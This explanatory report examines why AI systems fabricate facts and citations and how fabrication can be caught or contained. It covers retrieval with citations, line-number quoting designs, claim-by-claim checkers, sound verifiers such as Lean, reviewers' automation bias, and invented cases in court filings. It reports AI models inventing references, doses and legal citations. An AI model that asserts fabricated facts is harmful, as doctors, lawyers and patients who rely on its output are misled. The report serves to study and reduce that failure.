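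An invented reference is easy to expose, because a reader who looks it up will not find it. On the research questions, looking up every reference would have exposed about 46% of Claude's failed claims without web search, but only about 24% with it. For GPT-5.2, the share drops from about 37% to 12%. The remaining failures cite real papers, so to catch them a reader has to open the cited paper and compare it with the claim. Fan and colleagues' two human annotators took around ten hours to check just over 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim.

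Users may also misunderstand what a product has checked. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose AI tool produced citations to nonexistent cases. The citations ended up in eight court filings. She had mistakenly believed that the tool was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations.

The main counterargument is that nobody can check an unsourced claim. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve material fabricated by AI. Judges and opposing lawyers can expose an invented case because they can look up the citation. They would find it much harder to disprove an invented legal principle that had no citation.

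Search also reduced the total number of unsupported claims, not just those that are easy to catch. Claude's rate on research papers fell from 84% to 30%. Even a reader who checks nothing receives fewer unsupported claims with search, unless the citations lead them to rely on answers they would otherwise have ignored. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Kasneci and Kasneci measured how often that happens. On present evidence, retrieval with citations is clearly better than an answer from memory, but a citation should not count as proof that somebody has checked the claim.

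How a system displays its sources affects how much work it takes to check an answer. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that it show the exact passages it used, with their dates, and point out conflicts between sources instead of choosing one without telling the user. It should also separate what the sources state from what the model inferred, and decline to answer if the evidence is weak or contradictory. A lawyer who saw the date and the relevant sentence of the later decision beside the answer about *Arturo D.* could notice the error without reading either case in full.

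## How can a system be built so that a fabricated claim does no harm?

Retrieval gives the model the right document, but the model still writes the answer and can get a name, dose or date wrong. A stricter design follows the rule that a model should never be the source of an arbitrary fact. The model can still work out what the user wants, find where the fact is stored and write the sentence around it.

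The rule follows from the theory because neither Kalai and Vempala's floor nor Guo and Li's memory limit applies to a value that software copies from a database. Copying also meets Das and Srivastava's condition for avoiding fabrication entirely. The model may still choose the wrong value, but somebody can trace it because a stored value has a date and a place in the record.

An invented hospital example shows how the rule works. A doctor asks what dose of a blood thinner Mr Hale should have tonight and whether he has ever reacted badly to it. The hospital's protocol sets the dose at 1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Mr Hale's record gives his weight as 72 kg and contains nothing about past reactions. The right answer is 72 mg, with a note that the record has no entry on reactions. A chatbot answering from memory would have to make up his weight.

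### Sorting a question by type of fact

The system first splits the question into parts and sends each part to a suitable source.

| Part of the question | Type of fact | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Hale's weight | Recorded | The weight field in his record |
| Dose per kilogram | Recorded | The hospital's protocol |
| Tonight's dose | Calculated | A calculator |
| Past reactions | Not recorded | None, so the system reports that it found no entry |

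The last row is the easiest to get wrong. If the record has no entry on reactions, it is accurate to report that, but "he has never reacted badly to it" is a fabrication, even if it later turns out to be correct.

Kalai and colleagues' database with a calculator, which never fabricates, is the purest version of this design. Its main drawback is limited coverage. A patient's weight usually has its own field, but the reason a doctor stopped a drug may appear only in a free-text note, where software cannot simply look it up.

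A model still has to do the sorting, and it needs a way to report that no source fits. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers doctors' questions from hospital guidelines. The model first picks one guideline from a list, and is instructed to pick the closest one if none matches perfectly. This did no harm in the tests, because the researchers had written the questions around the guidelines. On a ward, the same instruction could produce an answer about the wrong condition, so it would be safer to add a "none of these" option to the list.

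### Letting software insert the stored text

Ive and colleagues then compared ways of extracting text from the chosen guideline. In the method that worked best on short guidelines, software numbers the lines, the model replies with line numbers such as 12–18, and the software prints those lines. The model writes none of the text that the doctor reads, so it cannot change a dose. A model asked to copy sentences word for word could still alter one.

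Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper rated the answers to 96 questions about acute care. They compared the line-number method with one in which the model copied out the smallest safe set of sentences. Both methods used gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights.

| | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant or very relevant | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Neither too much nor too little | 62.5% | 51.0% |
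| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Major unnecessary addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The short answers could be dangerous. In an answer on how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the second method omitted both follow-up by a heart specialist and the drug that protects the stomach from the treatment. The line-number method had no major omissions, but its instructions told the model to include any line it was unsure about. This made answers unwieldy on long national guidelines. With GPT-5-mini they averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers.

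A system that only quotes can still quote the wrong thing. Four of the 96 line-number answers were irrelevant. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a similar system for research papers and call it "hallucination-free". They tested how well models pick out the relevant words in 100 pairs of queries and passages. The best model scored 53.6, where 100 means selecting exactly the words that human annotators had marked. The annotators found the task subjective, so a perfect score is unrealistic, but the result is far from guaranteeing that the user gets the right passage. Selecting text is also harder when the source is not plain prose. Ive and colleagues left out tables and flowcharts, where many guidelines put their doses.

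Values from a patient's record can work the same way. For Mr Hale, the model would write a sentence with a gap in it, such as "Tonight's dose is [dose per kilogram × weight]", and the software would fetch the two values, multiply them and fill in 72 mg. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the software has nothing to insert and stops. The software should also block any number or drug name that the model types itself, since the model could otherwise fabricate in the words around the gap.

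The remaining failure is that the model can select a real value from the wrong entry. Suppose Mr Hale weighed 85 kg last year and the model points to that entry. The system then recommends 85 mg, and every figure has a genuine source. Printing the date beside the weight gives the doctor a chance to notice that it is out of date.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Some answers need free text. A doctor may want a summary of why Mr Hale takes the drug, which no single field contains. The usual safeguard is to split the model's text into short claims, search the source for evidence on each, and have another model decide whether the evidence supports it. "He has taken the drug without problems since his knee operation in March" contains at least three claims: that he takes it, that he started after a knee operation in March, and that he has had no problems.

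The most detailed account of how such a checker fails comes from Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with five retrieved passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote whatever the checker rejected. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search methods, then went through all 606 rejected claims by hand:

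- 284 contradicted the guidelines.
- 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong.
- 50 were correct according to another source.
- 37 came from a different version of a guideline.

Fewer than half of the rejections were therefore justified, although a hospital would probably also want to know about claims from an outdated guideline. A single run of the checker caught only 36% to 41% of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The true detection rates are probably lower, because an error counted as known only if some run had flagged it.

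A clinical expert also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. From these, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, which amounts to about 450 wrong claims in 1,920 answers, or nearly one for every four answers. Because the sample is small, the plausible range is wide, from one wrong claim per twenty answers to one per two. The paper's headline result, that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, counts only errors the checker was still rejecting when the process ended, so it leaves out every error the checker had accepted.

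Rewriting rejected claims introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker was still rejecting in the final answers. In some cases, the checker mistakenly rejected a correct claim and the model changed it into a false one. Deleting rejected claims or passing them to a person avoids this problem, but deletion loses some correct claims and human review adds work. Checking cost less than two cents per answer.

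Checkers do better when they have the whole source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models full opinions from New York's highest court and 3,396 claims about them, most of them deliberately corrupted. The models accepted between 3.5% and 19.2% of the unsupported claims. On average they accepted 4% of the claims that the opinion contradicted but 15% of those it did not mention. The worst model accepted nearly half of the unmentioned claims. Mr Hale's supposed lack of problems is a claim of this kind, because the record neither confirms nor contradicts it.

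Automatic detectors can also miss wrong numbers. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared one detector with human judgements on 50 examples of financial text. The detector missed 1% of overt fabrications but 47% of the cases in which the source did not support the size of a figure. A medical dose that is wrong by a factor of two is a similar problem, although results from financial text may not carry over to medicine.

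The published rates are hard to compare, because each test used different material and a different definition of an error.

| What the checker examined | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology claims, against guideline passages (one run) | 59–64% of known errors | About half of all flags |
| Legal claims, against the full opinion (seven models) | 3–19% | 0–11% of supported claims |
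| Financial statements, against a source text | 1% of overt fabrications, 47% of errors of size | 13% for overt fabrications |
| Citations, by whether they are genuine (one tool) | At most 20% | 5–8% of real citations |

The last row comes from *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that look for fabricated citations. When fabrications are rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% to 8% is high enough to make most flags wrong. If 20 of 1,000 citations (2%) are fabricated, the tool flags about 50 to 80 of the 980 real ones. Even if it caught all 20 fabrications, between 70% and 80% of its flags would be false alarms. For some other tools in *HALLMARK*, false alarms make up more than 95% of flags. Changing only the wording of the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a hospital has to measure the rate again whenever it edits the prompt.

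The main evidence for patient records comes from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's notes. One summary stated that a patient had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the notes, staff had inserted it for a procedure. On short claims from AI-written summaries, the best version of the system agreed with the clinicians' consensus 88.8% of the time, about as often as individual clinicians agreed with each other. Agreement fell to 71% when the system retrieved 5 facts per claim instead of 50.

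These figures measure how often a checker agreed with the clinicians, not how many errors it caught. Most of the claims were true, so a checker could agree often and still miss many errors. When at least one of three clinicians had judged that the record did not support a claim from an AI-written summary, the clinicians agreed with each other only about a third of the time.

Chung and colleagues also point out that their system treats the record as true and cannot detect omissions from a summary. If a nurse typed Mr Hale's weight as 27 kg instead of 72, the checker would confirm a dose of 27 mg.

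A different kind of checker uses the model's internal calculations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing how much each part of an answer depended on the supplied document. Fabricated parts tended to depend more on what the model had already written. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of most commercial chatbots don't have.

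### Verifiers that cannot accept a falsehood

All these checkers are language models or programs that recognise patterns, and they can accept false statements. Some other verifiers are sound, which in logic means that they never accept a false statement, though they may reject true ones or return no answer.

Computer-checked proof is the clearest case. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor or an unreliable model wrote the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it with Claude, the company's AI, but readers can trust the result without trusting Claude. If a model produces 99 false proofs for every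 correct one, the program rejects the false ones, so they waste computing time but don't mislead anyone.

Soundness also makes it safe to retry. Suppose a model keeps producing false answers and an ordinary checker wrongly accepts 10% of them. If the system retries until an answer passes, and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that a false answer gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a sound verifier, that chance is zero however many attempts the model makes. The rewriting loop in Masimov and colleagues' system has the weakness of the ordinary checker, since it stops as soon as its checker finds no problem.

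The guarantee covers only the statement that the verifier checked. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. In Mr Hale's case, a hospital can build sound checks that 72 is the number in the weight field, that 72 × 1 equals 72, and that the drug is on the hospital's list. It cannot build such checks for whether the weight is still correct or whether the protocol suits a patient with his other illnesses. Most questions in medicine and law depend on judgements like these, so sound verifiers can cover only a small part of the work.

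### Why several models can share one error

Where no sound verifier exists, a designer might ask several models and accept the majority answer. This works very well only if the models' errors are independent, and in Demir and Canbaz's results they were strongly correlated. Given each model's accuracy, independent errors would have made four or more of the seven models wrong on about 4 of the 3,396 claims, but four or more were wrong on 158. All seven were wrong on 8 claims, although even one such case would be extremely unlikely if errors were independent.

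Models share errors partly because some claims are harder for everyone, and partly because the models learned from much of the same text and so tend to have the same background assumptions and misconceptions. Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong, and repeatedly found that the models had relied on their knowledge of the law over the document. One claim described an appeal as being about leaving the scene of an accident. The opinion gave only the statute number, and many models supplied its meaning from memory. The description was legally accurate, so some of these shared "errors" are errors only under a very strict definition of support. Relying on memory would be harmful, though, if the model's background knowledge did not fit the case.

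This is likely to happen with doses. If several models had to answer the question about Mr Hale from memory, they might all give the usual adult dose because it appears throughout their training data. Their agreement wouldn't show that the dose suits him. Agreement is better evidence about a fact such as a stranger's birthday, because models that lack the answer are unlikely to give the same date.

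Comparing several answers from one model has the same weakness, and it is worse. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system for questions about clinical notes that drafts five answers and keeps only the claims that the drafts consistently support. Like other agreement checks, it misses a fabricated claim that appears in all five drafts.

Disagreement between two models is often more useful than agreement because it can help decide which claims a person should check first. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck claims that GPT-4.1-mini had judged. The two models gave the same verdict on 74% of a sample that included all the rejected claims. Among the accepted claims that the expert reviewed, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 it did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and GPT-5.4 had also written the answers,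 so it was not a fully independent judge.

### A gate built from several signals

Another approach combines different kinds of evidence in one decision about whether to answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a design with two parts. The model receives an instruction to abstain if the evidence is insufficient. Separately, a program calculates a "support deficit":

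S = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree. P measures how similar the answer stays when the program rewords the question, and C is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the supplied text. The system declines to answer if the model declines or if S is above 0.55.

The main test had 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. Ten were answerable. The rest had missing, contradictory or irrelevant evidence, or came with pressure to answer anyway. The table gives the share of all 50 questions on which each version's answer counted as a hallucination.

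| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction only | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Program only | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With both safeguards, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each declined one of the ten answerable questions. The test is too small for firm conclusions, since a true error rate of about 6% could still produce no errors in 50 questions. For these two models, the instruction alone did just as well, so adding the program only increased the number of model calls, to 22 per question in the full design.

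The program did help the weakest model. In another test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text, so the correct response was always to decline. GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62% of them with the instruction alone and all of them with the program. A separate gate can therefore protect against a model that does not follow instructions reliably. All three models are old, and current ones may need it less.

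The program's worst results came from contradictory sources. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answered 70% of these questions when they should have declined, because they consistently relied on one source. The answers that got through scored at least 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for stability and 0.26 for overlap with the text. Even an answer with all three minimum scores would have a support deficit of 0.54, just under the limit. If one note gives Mr Hale's weight as 72 kg and another gives 65 kg, the program would probably let through a dose based on either weight. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for conflicts between sources. For a weight, software can compare the two numbers without a language model.

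### Limiting what an error can do

Some errors will pass every check, so the design must also limit the harm they can do. A model that can use tools may act on an error, for example by changing a prescription. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the model only propose actions, while separate software decides which ones to allow. The permissions then don't depend on anything the model writes. If the software cannot determine whether an instruction came from an authorised person or a retrieved document, it should block the action.

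They also recommend stricter checks for riskier actions. Low-risk actions can run automatically, medium-risk actions need a person to confirm them with the evidence on screen, and high-risk actions need independent verification. In Mr Hale's case, displaying his weight could be automatic. The 72 mg would appear as a draft order that does nothing until the doctor signs it. Changing the rate of an infusion pump would need a second person with separate access to the record. How reliably people catch errors at these points is a separate question.

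Kasneci and Kasneci offer an argument but no measurements, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The reasoning is still strong, because these limits work whatever caused the error, whether a fabrication, a misread document, a mistyped weight or an attack by an outsider.

Hard limits on values are the easiest safeguard to add. The ordering software could reject any dose of this drug above 150 mg, or any weight that differs by more than 20% from the previous one. The second rule would catch the nurse's mistake of typing 27 instead of 72. These limits catch large errors but miss small ones. An incorrect dose of 80 mg for Mr Hale, for example, would pass both rules. Small errors are common. Of the 59 distinct errors that Masimov and colleagues confirmed, 25 were wrong numbers, such as shifted thresholds or doses, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation.

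Delays and reversible steps give people time to find fabricated claims. A non-urgent order can wait for the pharmacist's next round, and the system can prepare a change without deleting the earlier prescription. Holding back an urgent order, however, may do more harm than a small error in the dose. The length of the delay should therefore depend on the drug and the patient, not on the model's confidence.

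Finally, the system should record every value it uses. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend logging the evidence behind each action, any signs of uncertainty at the time and the rule that permitted it. For Mr Hale's dose, the log would show where the 72 kg came from (the weight field), when a nurse entered it, which version of the protocol supplied the dose per kilogram and who signed the order. If somebody later finds that the ward's scales were faulty, the hospital can search the log for every dose that depended on them.

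## Do human reviewers catch the fabrications that remain?

Many systems rely on a person as the last safeguard, such as a doctor who signs a draft order or a lawyer who signs a brief. Signing makes that person responsible, but it prevents harm only if they notice errors. How often people notice depends heavily on the task. In one test, radiologists looking for errors in written reports found 80% to 89% of them. In another, doctors who received an AI system's advice correctly answered only about a third of the questions the system got wrong.

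### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result from it, following incorrect advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag.

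Limited attention explains much of this, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. A busy person checks a usually reliable source less closely, so vigilance can fall as a system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases. At that rate, a reviewer sees about 67 clean cases for every one with a fabrication, but about 147 of every 10,000 cases still contain one. Kasneci and Kasneci hypothesise that a gap they call "calibration debt" may open up, because each satisfactory use increases reliance and serious errors are too rare to reduce it again. They have not measured this.

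Fluent, confident text may make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is better support for another effect, reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education: people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, points out that a lawyer reviewing a brief can look up a citation, but nothing in the brief points to an important case it leaves out. To find that case, the lawyer has to repeat the research the tool was supposed to do.

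### Experiments with wrong advice

Training in AI does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

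The doctors who received flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

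| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures may not apply to a real product.

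In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

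Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In it, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries used CORA, a retrieval system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

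With CORA's help, doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But the study's figures also imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of those decisions. The doctors had initially been right in 48 of the 92, and they kept the right answer in only 31. In the other 44, they had also been wrong, and they never reached the right answer. They therefore ended up with the right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong.

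The doctors also rejected some good advice. CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so it did better alone than the doctors did with its help. Using a system can reduce doctors' mistakes even if they catch few of the system's mistakes.

When the AI is rarely wrong, reviewers can score well on average even if they fail to catch its errors. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a lung pathology system displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Accepting all of those errors would have lowered the pathologists' overall accuracy by at most 2.3 points. To find out whether its reviewers catch errors, a hospital has to look at the cases in which the system was wrong.

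### Reviews that caught most errors

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* gives the results of a test in which Gertz and colleagues seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors found 80.0%. The fastest reader took 25.1 seconds per report.

Four radiologists also did well in *RadMatch* (2026), which planted up to seven errors in each report. When a report had five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2 per reading. They raised few false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of error-free reports. But they considered 71% of the hallucinations they found clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter.

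These reviewers were asked to find errors, whereas the doctors who used CORA were trying to settle a diagnosis with an AI's answer in front of them. Many of the seeded errors were also visible in the text, such as a mention of the left lung in one line of a report and the right in another. The tests contained many more errors than a good system would produce, so reviewers in a hospital or law firm would probably catch a smaller share.

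Review can also work well when the reviewer already knows the facts. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, though omissions remained difficult to spot. A doctor who checks a note soon after the consultation can compare it with what the patient said, but a doctor who reads a summary of another ward's records cannot.

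### When checking takes as long as doing the work

In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. AI drafts save little time on messages to patients. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes an NYU study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, a gain that reviewing and editing may offset. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with patients found that drafts could add editing work, according to *ai drafts for patient portal replies*.

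Better work may also take longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. The improvement may justify the extra time in a difficult case, but not for an employer who bought the system to save time.

Lawyers face a similar problem. They must check what the tool produces, and this can use up nearly all the time it saves. Williams calls this the "verification-value paradox", a term from earlier work. Checking took five minutes per claim in Fan and colleagues' study, and at that rate a brief with 40 cited claims would take more than three hours. A reviewer whose employer allows only 20 minutes could check about four of those claims before signing.

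### Invented cases in court filings

Williams finds no body of evidence on how often lawyers catch errors in AI-drafted work. Court records show some of the errors they miss. The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It grew from 712 cases in December 2025 (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

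The total is still growing, but the number of new cases each quarter may be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools. The latest figures could rise if he finds more decisions from those months.

National counts are much smaller. National Magazine (2026) found that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 invented citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and 13 April 2026. A British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

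None of these counts can give an error rate. Charlotin's database mainly covers cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those a lawyer removed before filing. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so there is also no total to divide by. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

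The database is also weak evidence about professional review because, as Hicks notes, most of its cases involve people representing themselves. Sometimes it is unclear whether AI was responsible. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two nonexistent cases in a lawyer's brief. She could not explain them and said she had not used generative AI to write that section. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court did not determine where they came from, but that a different tracker still listed the case as an AI incident.

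*Flow-by-Flow* cites a legal dispute in which a lawyer unknowingly included invented cases in a filing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Peer reviewers at leading conferences have also missed fabricated references.

In England, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". Lawyers who don't realise that a model wrote a search result may not apply their office's AI rules to it.

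Even lawyers who know that a filing contains fabrications may fail to remove them. Masnick (2026) reports in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, submitted a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer in Delaware who admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations, then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of real cases.

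### Do changes to the review help?

Showing the source beside each claim is the most common remedy, but Chanda and colleagues' results show how it can go wrong. The table covers the decisions where the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Doctor thought a source supported CORA | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: doctor switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
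| CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Sources seem to help people accept good advice, but they can also make bad advice persuasive. The second row covers only 48 decisions. Every doctor saw sources, and the researchers did not randomly assign the doctors' opinions of them, so the table shows an association rather than the effect of adding sources. Doctors were right to take support seriously, since CORA was correct on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others.

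*Trusting the Tool* cites work showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. This suggests that sources should help when reviewers can check them easily. A reviewer can check a highlighted line with Mr Hale's weight and the date in seconds, while a link to a 60-page guideline mainly makes the answer look well supported.

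Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's answer can also reduce over-reliance, and *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment in which this kind of step did so. It doesn't remove the problem. The doctors in the CORA study all answered first and still gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. That study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell from it how much the step helped. The main drawback is that reviewers have to do the work themselves, which may be acceptable for a few critical values. For example, a pharmacist could calculate Mr Hale's dose before seeing the system's 72 mg.

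The case for marking the claims most likely to be wrong is weaker. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) uses this approach to show the person checking a summary its unsupported claims and omissions. Its value depends on how accurate the marks are. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that GPT-5 found 84% of the errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but the paper's figures imply that about six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. False alarms often lead people to ignore a warning system, and automation bias suggests that reviewers would check unmarked claims less closely.

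Planting known errors is a good way to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, as the radiology tests show. A hospital could occasionally put a wrong dose into a draft and record whether the reviewer catches it, as long as software blocks the draft from reaching a patient. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or the measured catch rate will be misleading. None of the experiments described here tested whether regular planting also keeps reviewers alert, though it would at least make errors less rare.

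### Who answers for an unchecked error?

Courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it. The leading American case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), led to the $5,000 fine for invented cases. Hicks quotes the judge as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska court repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. It struck the invented cases and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

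In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association likewise tells lawyers to understand an AI tool's capabilities and limitations and to verify its output. State bodies in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina have also issued guidance requiring lawyers to understand these tools, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone filing an AI-assisted document, including people without a lawyer, to "carefully review" it and make sure it contains no invented cases. A signature certifies that the review took place.

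Williams argues that these rules assume knowledge that nobody has. Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to check less if earlier tests give good reason to rely on a tool. But a tool that summarises short documents well may fail on long ones, and a model can change without notice. Written policies don't solve this. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm required independent verification of AI output, and one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar problem in organisations that make someone responsible for checking without giving them enough time, evidence or authority to do it.

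A lawyer can meet the duty to verify more easily for invented citations than for omissions and misread judgments. Williams lists what she can do when full checking is expensive: turn down the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can check, check everything anyway, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. The last option may leave her liable for whatever she missed.

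## How can a deployer tell whether the remaining error is small enough?

A hospital or law firm that cannot check every output has to decide how much remaining error it will accept. The proven minimum error rates are of little help, because they apply only to calibrated base models. A deployer can instead start from the harm it is willing to tolerate and work back to an error rate.

### From harm to an error rate

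For each type of claim,

expected harm = error rate × number of claims × share of errors that reach a decision × cost of each

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital treating Mr Hale expects its system to state 10,000 doses a month, and that staff would act on one in ten of the wrong ones. Its current process leads to one wrong dose a month, and the hospital does not want to do worse. The system can then get at most 1 ÷ (10,000 × 0.1), or 0.1%, of its doses wrong. If its errors tend to be more dangerous than the staff's, the limit must be lower. A wrong visiting hour does far less harm, so it needs a separate, looser limit. The same estimate of harm gives the penalty L in the rule that Kalai and colleagues use to decide when a model should answer.

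The hospital has to count errors the same way for both processes. If it checks every dose from the new system but learns of its staff's mistakes only from incident reports, the system will look worse than it is.

### Small rates over many claims

A low error rate per claim can still mean a high chance of error in a long document. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a document with 50 claims contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

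| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

To keep 99% of 50-claim documents free of errors, the system would need an error rate of about 0.02% per claim if errors were independent. But errors often cluster, for example when a model confuses two patients and gets several details wrong at once. At the same error rate per claim, clustering means that fewer documents contain errors, but each of those documents has more of them on average. A buyer who hears that a product is "99% accurate" should therefore ask whether that means 99% of claims or 99% of documents.

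### Two checks that miss the same errors

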